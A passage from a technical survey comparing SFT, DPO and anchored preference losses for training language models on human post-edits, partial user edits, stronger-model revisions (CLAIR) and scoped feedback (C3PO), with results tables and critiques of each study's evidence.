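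There are also ways to use the draft other than DPO and IPO. In *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, Yao (2023) used a method called SALT to train models on edited and original summaries together, including medical ones. SALT outperformed DPO on the same edits.

### Edits of an older model's output

Imitating Berger and colleagues' German post-edits helped because the edits were clearly better than what Tower-Base could write. But companies replace translation models faster than they can pay for new edits, so their existing edits often correct an older system that the current model outperforms. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) studied this case at Amazon in *StalePO*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on about 24,000 Hindi post-edits of older systems' output, selected for conversational style and tidier punctuation.

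Editors correct a text instead of translating afresh, so their post-edits stay close to the old system's output. Turning that output into the post-edits required changing about 43% of the words, compared with 52% for the new model's output. As a result, the post-edits are better than the new model's output in a few respects, such as style, and worse in most others.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged new translations on seven aspects, including accuracy, terminology, style and fluency, and the main measure was the share of translations that passed all seven. SFT on the post-edits raised this share by 1.8 percentage points. DPO, with the post-edit preferred to the old output, lowered it by 0.4 points, which is within the noise. StalePO, the paper's own method, raised it by 14.9 points, and professional translators who checked 2,000 of the segments found a gain of 13.8 points.

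StalePO has three parts. The first is a preference term that tends to make both texts less likely, and the old output more so. (It comes from the anchored objectives of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, which the next section covers.) The second protects a translation $y_b$ that the model itself produced before training:

$$\max\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b \mid x)}\right)$$

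This penalty is zero if the model's own translation is at least as likely as before, and grows as its probability falls below that level. The third part limits how far the model's next-token probabilities can drift from the reference model's at each position. The model thus learns what the editors moved away from without learning to write like them.

Dhaipule and colleagues conclude that all three parts are necessary. The evidence for the first two is good, because the downward push alone gained 0.6 points and the protective term alone lost 0.2, while the two together gained 7.4. The method therefore works to some degree without the third part, though adding it roughly doubled the gain. They trained each version once, so the error bars reflect only repeated sampling from the same trained model.

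Despite this improvement, the share of translations that passed on accuracy fell by 5.4 points according to Claude and by 3.5 according to the translators, as the model simplified text that did not need it. In Turkish, where the researchers did not select the edits for style, StalePO gained 4.6 points and DPO again gained nothing.

These results are consistent with those of Berger and colleagues. Dhaipule and colleagues say that imitation is the better choice where the edits are uniformly better than the model's own output. The two studies differ in how the editors' text compares with the model's, which a developer can measure before choosing a loss.

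The choice of metric can hide the problem. On BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, SFT scored 45.8, the untrained model 37.4 and StalePO 36.4. The references were post-edits, so the model trained to imitate post-edits had an advantage. Berger and colleagues had also seen word-overlap scores fall under preference training, with no visible loss of quality.

### Users who fix only part of a draft

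Translators usually have to correct the whole text, but someone using a writing assistant may fix only the worst sentence and send the rest unchanged. SFT then trains the model on text that still has faults. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) gives the first theoretical analysis of learning from such edits.

In their setting the reference model writes a draft $y$ for a prompt $x$, and the user turns it into $y'$ with probability $q(y' \mid x, y)$. If the user changes nothing, $y' = y$. The cost $c(x, y)$ is the expected amount of editing that a draft needs. The ideal model needs little editing without drifting far from the reference model, and it has the familiar form

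$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(-\frac{c(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Misra and colleagues make two assumptions about users. One, the balance equation, ties the direction of edits to the ideal model:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

If the ideal model gives the corrected Apollo answer four times as often as the flawed one, users must change the flawed answer to the corrected one four times as often as they do the reverse. The other assumption is that users produce the best possible answer with probability at least $\gamma$, whatever the draft. $\gamma$ is higher for thorough editors than for casual ones.

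It follows that editing brings any model's output closer to the ideal. Let $q \circ \pi$ stand for the distribution of texts after users have edited the drafts of a model $\pi$. Then

$$\lVert q \circ \pi - \pi^* \rVert \le (1 - \gamma)\, \lVert \pi - \pi^* \rVert$$

The bars denote total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The first step of the proof is that editing leaves the ideal distribution $\pi^*$ unchanged, because under the balance equation the edits into and out of each answer cancel. So we can compare the edited drafts of $\pi$ with those of $\pi^*$. In a share $\gamma$ of cases the user writes the best answer whatever the draft was, so the two can differ only in the remaining $1 - \gamma$.

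Suppose the drafts start at a distance of 0.8 from the ideal, and users fully correct a draft with probability 0.3. The lemma then guarantees that the distance after editing is at most 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. SFT learns to reproduce the edited texts, so even unlimited data would not improve this guarantee.

Deploying the new model and collecting fresh edits would lower the limit to 0.39, and a third round would lower it to 0.27. Misra and colleagues prove that an algorithm of this kind gets closer to the ideal over time if each round has enough edits, but they did not test it.

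### An error floor for SFT and a data requirement for DPO

Their two main theorems concern a single round with $n$ edits. Both bound a model's shortfall, which is how much worse it does than the ideal model once editing cost and drift from the reference model are added together. For SFT,

$$\text{shortfall} \le \varepsilon + O\big((1 - \gamma)\, D\big) \quad \text{if} \quad n \ge \Omega\!\left(\frac{\log(|\Pi| / \delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

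Here $D$ is the average distance between the reference model and the ideal one, $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce, $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, and $O$ and $\Omega$ hide constants. More data shrinks $\varepsilon$ but not the second term, which remains because edits are partial. This term is small if users edit thoroughly or if the drafts were already good.

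For DPO there is no such floor:

$$\text{shortfall} \le \varepsilon \quad \text{if} \quad n \ge \Omega\!\left(\frac{C^2 \log(|\Pi| / \delta)}{s^2\, \varepsilon^2}\right)$$

A partial edit is a poor target, but it is still better than the draft, and DPO needs only that comparison. However, the data must cover the answers that matter. The coefficient $C$ is how much larger a model's errors in relative log-probability can be on answers it would write itself than on the pairs in the data. (The paper's main text has $C$ where the proof in the appendix has $C^2$.) The other quantity, $s$, is the slope of $\sigma$ at the largest margin the analysis allows. It falls from 0.105 at a margin of 2 to 0.0025 at a margin of 6, which multiplies the required number of edits by about 1,800. Having no floor is therefore a real advantage only with enough data, or if training keeps the model near its starting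 point.

The balance equation fits some edits better than others. One person may well change "Hi" to "Hello" and another change it back. But someone who knows that Collins stayed in orbit will never edit a correct answer to put Collins on the Moon, so the equation requires the ideal model to give the flawed answer a probability of exactly zero. The formula for $\pi^*$ never assigns zero probability when editing costs are finite. Factual corrections violate the assumption because they run in only one direction, and they are also the kind of data for which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues warned against DPO.

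The proof for DPO has a further problem. One step replaces the real pairs of drafts and edits with pairs in which the user draws the edit from the ideal distribution, independently of the draft. But casual editors stay close to what the model wrote. Stating the coverage condition for the real pairs could repair the step, but $C$ would then depend on how people edit, and it could well be larger for partial edits. So the theorem doesn't establish that DPO is unaffected by partial edits, although the intuition behind it remains reasonable.

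### Simulated writers with hidden preferences

Misra and colleagues tested the predictions on two tasks, summarising articles and writing emails, from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024). Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts, and Qwen 3 32B simulated the user. The articles came from four domains, and for each domain the simulated user had a hidden list of preferences, such as a structured text with a professional greeting and closing. Llama had to infer from the article which preferences applied.

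A strong user edited the draft to satisfy every preference on the list, while a weak user picked some of the preferences at random each time and ignored the others. Both would be content with the same text, so in the theory's terms they share an ideal model and differ in $\gamma$. Each kind of user supplied 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails for training. Testing used only the strong user.

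The table gives the average editing cost over 200 test drafts and three repetitions. The cost is the number of tokens the user inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better. The combined loss is the DPO loss plus a weighted SFT loss. The last row shows a bandit algorithm, which chooses one of the three trained models for each new draft. It favours models whose drafts have needed little editing, with a bonus for models it has rarely tried.

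| Training | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.511 | 0.492 |
| SFT | 0.538 | 0.930 | 0.416 | 0.454 |
| DPO | 1.079 | 0.827 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Combined loss | 0.209 | 0.359 | 0.344 | 0.486 |
| Bandit choice among the three | 0.277 | 0.440 | 0.420 | 0.374 |

On summaries, the SFT results matched the theory's prediction. SFT on complete edits cut the cost by more than 40%, while SFT on partial edits barely reduced it. On emails, the difference was in the same direction but small.

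The case for DPO is weaker. DPO beat SFT by 0.10 with partial edits of summaries, but SFT's cost varied by 0.19 between repetitions. When Llama 3.3 70B simulated the user at test time, SFT did slightly better, with a cost of 0.770 compared with 0.780 for DPO. On emails, DPO did better with both partial and complete edits, so the quality of the edits doesn't explain its lead there.

With complete edits of summaries, DPO's cost rose to 1.079, which was worse than with partial edits or no training at all. This fits the theory badly, because the bound gives no reason to expect better edits to hurt. However, an upper bound on the error is compatible with almost any result when there is too little data.

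The researchers' choice of training settings may have contributed. They picked the settings that gave held-out edits the highest probability, which means they selected by SFT loss. DPO can improve a model's answers while the probability of the edits falls, as it did in the German translations. Misra and colleagues concede that settings chosen this way may not perform best at test time, and mention this as a possible reason the combined loss barely improved on the untrained model for emails with a weak user.

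On summaries, by contrast, the combined loss did far better than either loss alone. This resembles the Russian translations, where a preference loss became useful once SFT had raised the edits' probability. But Llama could already write summaries, so the explanation can't be quite the same. Here the SFT term may have helped mainly by stopping DPO from making the edits unlikely.

Misra and colleagues recommend the bandit because it had the smallest shortfall in its worst setting, but the difference between its 0.159 and the combined loss's 0.161 is within the noise. In the third column, the bandit did worse than every model it could choose from, which must be due to chance because a mixture can't do worse on average than all of its components. The method makes most sense where a company doesn't know in advance how its users edit and has no time to retrain.

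### Drafts that don't stop

Models trained with DPO or the combined loss tended to repeat themselves until they reached the limit of 1,000 tokens, and no setting the researchers tried prevented it. For every method, they therefore cut off each draft once it had repeated 200 characters in a row. The preference-trained models would presumably have looked worse without this filter, so their scores reflect both the training and the filter. Repetition can't fully explain the average of 1.079, however. Deleting surplus text adds at most 1 per token of the draft, so an average above 1 means that at least some edits also made the text longer.

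*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) reports the same weakness in models trained to fill gaps in code, where a good completion has to end at the right place. DPO collapsed, and the paper attributes this partly to completions that ran past the end of the gap. SFT on the preferred completions alone did about as well as ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss. A model can avoid a rejected answer in many ways, including by never stopping, whereas an SFT target shows it where to stop.

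Imitating people also has side effects. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), teachers' comments served as SFT targets and as the preferred answers for DPO. The first DPO settings produced malformed text, so the researchers had to halve the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. SFT on essay feedback had no such trouble, but the resulting model exaggerated the teachers' habits. Questions appeared in 41.5% of the model's comments, compared with 27% of the teachers', and the model repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as they did.

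### What a simulated user leaves out

Using a language model as the user makes an experiment cheap and repeatable, but neither of the two papers on user edits tested its methods with real people. Qwen 3 32B is also larger than the model it corrected, so its edits may have improved the drafts in ways unrelated to the hidden preferences. Part of SFT's gain could come from imitating a model that writes better.

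The weak user chose at random which preferences to apply in each edit, so every preference appeared in some of the edits and a model could learn the whole list from many partial corrections. But real people may overlook the same fault every time, because they don't notice it or don't know it is a fault. The assumption that users sometimes produce the best answer rules this out. When it does happen, the draft and the edit share the fault, so SFT makes the fault more likely and DPO gets no signal to remove it.

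## Revisions by a stronger model: the CLAIR and APO experiments

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used a method called Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR) to test whether it matters that a revision stays close to the original answer. The studies that used human edits and Constitutional AI also had pairs of original and revised answers, but did not test this. In CLAIR, a model answers a prompt, a stronger model revises the answer as lightly as it can, and the two versions form a preference pair. For comparison, the stronger model also answered the same prompts from scratch.

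### Light revisions and fresh answers

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, already a well-tuned chat model in 2024, using revisions written by GPT-4-turbo. They instructed GPT-4-turbo to act as a teacher and make a student's answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, copying whatever needed no correction. Before revising, it wrote out its reasoning about what to improve. This reasoning is the only critique in the experiment, and the researchers did not report checking whether the revisions followed it.

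In the paper's worked example, a user supplies a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and asks how relevant the example "A restaurant in Paris" is. Llama counts two Parisian restaurants in one line and three in the next. The revision corrects the count and keeps the outline of the answer. It also makes two changes that don't correct errors, adding a remark about Paris as a "culinary capital" and dropping Llama's closing question.

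The researchers built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts. In the table, overlap is the number of distinct tokens found in both answers divided by the number found in either.

| Dataset | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Overlap | Character edits between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4-turbo's revision | Llama's answer | 43% | 1,108 |
| Stronger Preferred | GPT-4-turbo's fresh answer | Llama's answer | 24% | 1,607 |
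| On-policy judge | The better of two Llama answers | The other one | 39% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judge | The better of two answers by other models | The other one | 18% | 1,203 |

CLAIR and Stronger Preferred use the same model to write the preferred answers and have the same rejected answers, so comparing them separates the effect of closeness to the original from the effect of that model's ability. CLAIR's revisions are not especially light, though, since two answers that Llama writes separately share almost as many tokens as an original answer and its CLAIR revision.

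### Losses that say which way each answer should move

Anchored preference optimization (APO) is a family of losses that set the direction in which each answer's probability should move, which DPO leaves open. Let $r^+$ be the change in the preferred answer's log-probability since training began, multiplied by $\beta$, and $r^-$ the same for the rejected answer. DPO depends only on $r^+ - r^-$. APO-zero scores the two changes separately:

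$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r^+) + \sigma(r^-)$$

This loss is lowest when the preferred answer has risen well above its starting probability and the rejected one has fallen well below. The other variant, APO-down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r^+) - \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$$

The first term of the APO-down loss rewards a lower probability for the preferred answer, and the second rewards a wider margin between the preferred and rejected answers. Training therefore lowers the probability of both answers, and lowers that of the rejected answer more.

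Log-probabilities of answers several hundred tokens long can easily change by tens of units. Here are two outcomes with the same margin of 40, with $\beta = 0.1$:

| Change in preferred answer | Change in rejected answer | DPO loss | APO-zero loss | APO-down loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −60 | 0.018 | −0.117 | −0.863 |
| +20 | −20 | 0.018 | −0.762 | −0.101 |

DPO treats the outcomes as equal, APO-zero favours the second and APO-down the first.

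APO-zero relies on the shape of $\sigma$, which is steep near zero and flat far from it. At the start of training, APO-zero pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down with equal strength, as DPO does throughout. In the first row of the table, the upward push is about 43 times as strong as the downward push. When changes are small, the two pushes are still nearly equal, so APO-zero does little to keep the preferred answer from falling. In the Apollo example, the APO-zero loss is −0.0517 when both answers fall and −0.0519 when the revision rises.

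D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero when the preferred answers are better than what the model already writes, and APO-down when they are worse. A stronger model's revisions should be better, so APO-zero fits them. The post-edits in the StalePO study were mostly worse than the model's own answers, which is why that method adopted the APO-down loss.

### Revisions suit DPO and fresh answers suit SFT

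Each model trained for 18 passes over its data, and the researchers tested a saved copy after every pass. The main test was MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. Llama began at 41.45% on the June 2024 version and 40.5% on the August version, which has different questions. The table gives the change in percentage points for the best of the 18 copies and the average change over all 18. The last column gives the change in win rate on AlpacaEval, averaged over the two copies that did best on MixEval-Hard. AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4 model to compare answers and corrects statistically for their length.

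| Preferred answers | Training | June, best | June, average | August, best | August, average | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR revisions | SFT | 0.65 | −0.91 | 2.70 | 0.92 | −0.47 |
| CLAIR revisions | DPO | 0.55 | −1.68 | 5.05 | 2.77 | 2.65 |
| CLAIR revisions | APO-zero | 7.65 | 2.93 | 5.95 | 4.39 | 5.08 |
| CLAIR revisions | APO-down | −1.05 | −5.22 | −1.20 | −3.61 | −6.30 |
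| Fresh GPT-4-turbo answers | SFT | 2.45 | 0.49 | 5.05 | 2.73 | 6.99 |
| Fresh GPT-4-turbo answers | DPO | −5.00 | −6.94 | −3.10 | −4.40 | −2.89 |
| Fresh GPT-4-turbo answers | APO-zero | −1.70 | −2.72 | −4.85 | −12.02 | 0.89 |
| Fresh GPT-4-turbo answers | APO-down | −6.50 | −12.51 | 1.65 | 0.16 | 1.87 |
| Llama's better answers | SFT | 0.65 | −0.91 | 4.20 | 2.55 | 1.34 |
| Llama's better answers | DPO | 4.00 | 0.56 | 5.20 | 2.71 | 4.98 |
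| Llama's better answers | APO-zero | 4.65 | 0.02 | 5.35 | 2.19 | 5.51 |
| Llama's better answers | APO-down | 3.65 | 1.60 | 4.25 | 3.06 | 7.63 |

(Two entries look like slips. The June figures for SFT on CLAIR data repeat those for SFT on Llama's own answers, and a later version of the paper gives 0.95 and −1.63. The two APO rows for fresh answers seem to have changed places between June and August.)

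Revisions did better than fresh answers in every column with DPO, by five to eight points on MixEval-Hard, but worse in every column with SFT. This makes sense if SFT benefits from the best complete answer, which was probably GPT-4-turbo's own rather than a repaired Llama answer, while DPO benefits from a pair whose differences are mostly improvements.

The SFT result also counts against the ILF papers' idea that targets closer to the model's own text are easier to learn. But that run seems to have had a separate problem, which may have hurt its performance. SFT on CLAIR revisions lengthened answers by 6,108 characters on average, compared with 1,883 for SFT on fresh answers, which suggests that the model sometimes failed to stop. The researchers cut training answers off at 512 tokens, so the model never saw where the longer ones ended.

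The results on the off-policy dataset somewhat support the rule for choosing a loss. About 80% of the dataset's preferred answers came from models weaker than Llama 3 8B Instruct, and APO-down did best on it, with a June gain of 2.70 compared with 0.80 for APO-zero.

### How much of the 7.65 points is real

The gain of 7.65 points closes 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4-turbo on the June questions. However, it comes from the best of 18 copies, chosen by its score on the test itself. The copies' scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If that variation were independent noise, the best of 18 would score about 3.6 points above the average by luck alone. The average gain of 2.93 points is a fairer summary, and is still the highest in its column.

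The results also depend heavily on the choice of questions. DPO on CLAIR data lowered the average June score of its 18 copies by 1.68 points but raised the same copies' average August score by 2.77. On the August questions, the best DPO copy was within a point of the best APO-zero copy. On AlpacaEval, the highest score came from a different dataset, Llama's own better answers, with APO-down. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues prefer MixEval-Hard because it checks answers against known facts. They also doubt that AlpacaEval's length correction works for models that always write at length, since there are no short answers from which to estimate the effect of length.

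An appendix also reports results for an unpaired version of APO-zero, which splits each pair into two separate examples. The APO-zero loss is already a sum of one term per answer, so the two versions, as described, optimise the same thing and differ only in how answers are grouped into training batches. On CLAIR data, the unpaired version's best June gain was 1.40 points, compared with 7.65 for the paired version, and its average was −1.49. If batching can make this much difference, a single run per setting can't rank the losses reliably.

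More than half of the 7.65-point gain came from TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. The score on its 267 questions rose from 34.3% to 49.2%, which contributes about 4 points to the total. Revised answers to unrelated prompts are very unlikely to have taught Llama that many facts. The best models trained on the other three datasets also gained between 5 and 10 points on these questions, so training may have changed how Llama presents an answer or how readily it gives a definite one. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the CLAIR model's score fell from 43.7% to 39.0%.

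The difference between revisions and fresh answers under DPO is better supported than the ranking of the losses, because it is large and appears in both the averages and the maxima on both sets of questions.

### Style as a shortcut

A fresh answer to the Apollo question might open with a greeting, list the mission's facts under bold headings and mention in passing that Collins stayed in orbit. DPO can widen the margin between this answer and Llama's by making greetings and headings more likely, without changing what the model says about Collins. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues offer this explanation for the poor results with fresh answers. The probabilities moved in much the same way during training on CLAIR pairs as on pairs with fresh answers, so the researchers conclude that the differences within the pairs determined the outcome.

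Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, showed that DPO can push a model in the direction of such a difference, far past either answer. Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. After DPO on pairs where the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two, it used 81.1, making nearly every word a heading. When both answers had three headings, the average after DPO was 6.1. SFT on the three-heading answers moved the model towards its target, lowering the average to 4.4. If a reviser slightly prefers headings, DPO on its revisions could have the same effect as DPO on the three-heading and two-heading pairs.

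Using a stronger model's answers can make safety training less effective. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on 10,000 safety prompts. Some pairs combined one of the trained model's own answers with one from GPT-4o or a larger model of the same family. Other pairs consisted of two of the model's own answers, ranked by a reward model. The models trained only on their own answers were the best at resisting attempts to extract harmful content, and those trained on a stronger model's answers were the worst. The source of the answers made almost no difference to results on general benchmarks.

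When GPT-4o's answers were the preferred ones, the DPO loss dropped to nearly zero within the first few steps. A linear classifier could also tell the preferred answers from the rejected ones almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the writer rather than what makes an answer safe, though they could not find the cue responsible. In a related dataset, which paired human-chosen answers with the model's own, attacks succeeded 51% of the time. The rate was 49% after matching the answers' lengths, 60% after cleaning up the formatting, and 53% after matching relevance. The test used 100 prompts, so most of these differences are noise.

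Another possible explanation is that no judge confirmed that GPT-4o's answer was the safer one in the direct pairings, whereas a reward model ranked the models' own answers. If both answers were refusals, the pair taught the model to avoid its own way of refusing.

Wang and colleagues found that safety was best on the datasets where the classifier could separate the two answers moderately well, so very similar answers are not ideal either. Light revision should reduce differences in style, but it can't remove them, since the stronger model writes every changed word. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did not test whether a classifier could tell CLAIR's revisions from the originals.

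### Likelihood displacement in practice

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked log-probabilities on 100 held-out pairs from each of the four datasets. On every dataset, DPO at first behaved like APO-zero and kept the probabilities relatively high. It then behaved like APO-down for the rest of training, and the probabilities dropped. As in the Apollo example, the originals in the CLAIR data remained more likely than their revisions despite the wider margin. The paper plots these changes as curves but doesn't give numerical values.

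The same thing happened in a much larger model, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). The probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers fell steadily under DPO, even when the preferred answers were good. Training for too long improved some test scores but lowered others. NVIDIA added a small SFT loss on the preferred answers, partly because those answers did not come from the model being trained. It also used a reward model to keep only good preferred answers.

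NVIDIA then switched to a loss called reward-aware preference optimization, which trains the scaled margin to match the gap between a reward model's scores for the two answers. If the scores are 4.0 and 3.5, the target is 0.5, and the loss rises again if the margin exceeds it. IPO works the same way but doesn't set a separate target for each pair. A revision that fixes a comma therefore calls for a smaller change than one that fixes a fact. DPO had barely changed the share of prompts whose formatting instructions the model followed completely. One round with the new loss raised it from 61.7% to 78.2%, but that round also used 300,000 pairs instead of 160,000, so the loss may not account for the whole gain.

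Displacement is most harmful when both answers are acceptable. Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO on pairs of its own answers to try to make it refuse unsafe requests more often. Both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. Training lowered the probability of the preferred refusals, and the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Lightly revising an answer that was already safe produces a similar pair, so the later rounds of Constitutional AI, which changed little, would probably be a poor source of preference data.

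To find risky pairs in advance, Razin and colleagues compute a score from the network's hidden embeddings, the vectors from which it predicts each next token. With $H^+$ for the sum of these vectors over the preferred answer and $H^-$ for the sum over the rejected one, the score is

$$\langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. If the two sums are equal, the score is zero. If $H^-$ points the same way but is half as long, the score is negative, and if it is half as long again, the score is positive. Embeddings in current models mostly point in similar directions, so longer answers have longer sums. A revision that shortens an answer may therefore carry more risk than one that adds to it.

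In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues used a length-adjusted version of the score and kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Both this filtering and adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more.

Later work adds causes that don't appear in any single pair. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training on one pair also changes the probabilities of related answers in other pairs, which may make preferred answers less likely. This could happen if many originals in a dataset share a phrase that some of the revisions keep. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) emphasises that DPO depends strongly on the SFT model it starts from.

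In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the DPO loss so that developers can control how far the preferred answer's probability rises. They showed that a higher probability comes with a smaller margin over the rejected answer, and they report better results than DPO on MT-Bench. But *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites evidence that a higher probability can come with worse answers. The CLAIR experiments support this, since APO-zero kept the preferred answers' probabilities highest on every dataset but lowered the June score with fresh answers.

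Preventing the preferred answer from losing probability may matter more in mathematics than in conversation. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that only a few answers to a mathematical problem are correct, so any probability the preferred answer loses is likely to go to a wrong one.

### The writer's strength and the choice of loss

Some of the gains credited to preference training may come from a stronger writer or judge. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed that many open chat models were trained first with SFT on answers by GPT-3.5 and then on preferences judged by GPT-4. The second stage therefore introduced both a better model and a new loss.

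They separated the two by running SFT on GPT-4's answers to the same prompts. Preference training had raised win rates by more than 10 points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers for most models, but SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat it for every model they tried. When GPT-4 both wrote the SFT answers and judged the pairs, preference training added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4. This happened even though the same model judged in both training and testing, which should have favoured preference training.

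Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Training on preferences between the student's own answers improves the student, but the pairs contain hardly any answers as good as the teacher's, so imitating the teacher works better. Revisions by a stronger model avoid this limitation because they put better answers into the pairs.

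SFT, DPO and APO-zero all trained on the same GPT-4-turbo revisions, so who wrote the text doesn't confound the comparison of losses on CLAIR data. However, CLAIR and the on-policy dataset differ in who wrote the text. GPT-4-turbo wrote half of the text in CLAIR but only picked winners in the on-policy dataset, so CLAIR's lead on MixEval-Hard could reflect the writer as much as the method of revision.

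Later experiments suggest that preference training doesn't always need answers from a strong model. Geng and colleagues took Tülu 3 8B after SFT and trained it with DPO to prefer answers by Qwen 2.5 3B to answers by Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, although the 3B model scores only 57.5. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which was built with much larger models and GPT-4o as judge, gave 63.0. SFT on Qwen answers helped only when the Qwen model was stronger than Tülu. Even with answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, SFT raised the average less than DPO did with the 3B model's answers as the preferred ones.

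Geng and colleagues proved that this can work for a simple classifier. The better of two poor teachers is closer to the truth, so moving the student in the direction from the worse teacher to the better one partly corrects it. The student improves unless the teachers' errors align with its own, which is unlikely when there are many parameters.

However, a gap in quality between the two answers is not enough by itself. Training Tülu to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse, and both the preferred and rejected answers became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop in likelihood is especially harmful when both answers are better than the student's, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

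*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes instead that the quality of the preferred answers limits what DPO can achieve, and that the quality of the rejected ones often matters less. It argues that a model can't reasonably be expected to end up much better than the preferred answers. The Qwen experiment is a counterexample, at least on average benchmark scores. But the two accounts partly agree, because Geng and colleagues also found smaller gains when the preferred answers came from a model far below Tülu's level. Above that level, better answers made little difference.

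The starting model probably explains much of the conflict with Sharma and colleagues. Their models had little or no previous tuning, so they could learn much by imitating GPT-4. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, found that SFT on answers by Qwen3 32B made an already tuned model worse, probably because its earlier training had used better answers. DPO that preferred the same answers to those of the tiny Qwen3 0.6B brought strong gains in mathematics and code.

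These are fresh answers, the kind that did badly in the CLAIR experiments. But here the two models that wrote the answers belong to the same family, so they may share a style, and neither is the model in training. Preferring these answers doesn't teach the model to move away from its own way of writing.

The result also depends on details unrelated to the pairs. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) used the same Olmo data with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks. At first, DPO left the model less accurate than SFT had. The cause appeared to be a mechanism that spreads work evenly across the subnetworks. With that mechanism on, 54% of tokens went to a different first-choice subnetwork than before DPO. Switching it off reduced this to 5% and preserved the model's reasoning.

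Geng and colleagues suggest that useful pairs could also come from people lightly editing weak models' answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did not run the corresponding test for CLAIR, which would use a reviser no stronger than Llama.

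## Learning from one sentence of feedback without applying it everywhere

Most of the critiques so far concerned a single answer. People also give standing instructions, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", an example from *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024). Such feedback has a scope, the set of requests it applies to. An email to the boss with the emojis removed shows what the user wants in that case but not the scope, because it would look the same if the user wanted no emojis in any email, or none anywhere.

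Training on that email with either method may also change how the model writes a birthday message to a friend. If the model leaves out emojis there too, it has overgeneralized the feedback.

### Prompts inside, near and outside the scope

Stephan and colleagues' method, C3PO (Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization), needs only the sentence of feedback. GPT-4 lists categories of request in which the feedback might matter. For each category, it writes in-scope prompts, to which the feedback applies, and near-scope prompts, which look similar but to which it doesn't apply. If a user wants Python coding questions answered with code alone, a request for a basic Queue class in Python is in scope, while a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing is near-scope. A third set of prompts, unrelated to the feedback, comes from an existing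 dataset and includes questions such as when the Haitian revolution began.

The model first answers every prompt without seeing the feedback. For the in-scope prompts it then reads the feedback and revises its answer, which gives a preference pair. For the other two sets, its original answers become SFT targets. The loss adds the three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C3PO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{in scope}) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{out of scope}) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{near scope})$$

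The two SFT terms train the model to keep giving the answers it already gives. The model being trained writes all the answers, and GPT-4 supplies only prompts, so distribution mismatch is small. How faithfully the training data reflects the feedback depends on how the model interprets it, because C3PO has no step that rejects a bad revision.

Stephan and colleagues tried the method on 100 pieces of feedback, half written by them and half by GPT-4. One was to use heart or kiss emojis in texts to a girlfriend called Maddie, and another was to reply with gibberish to anything about dinosaurs. They trained Mistral 7B Instruct separately on each piece using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

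All 100 feedback sentences include the situations they apply to. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can learn a scope the user has stated, which is easier than inferring the scope of feedback that only says "too long".

### The effect of the loss and the effect of the extra data

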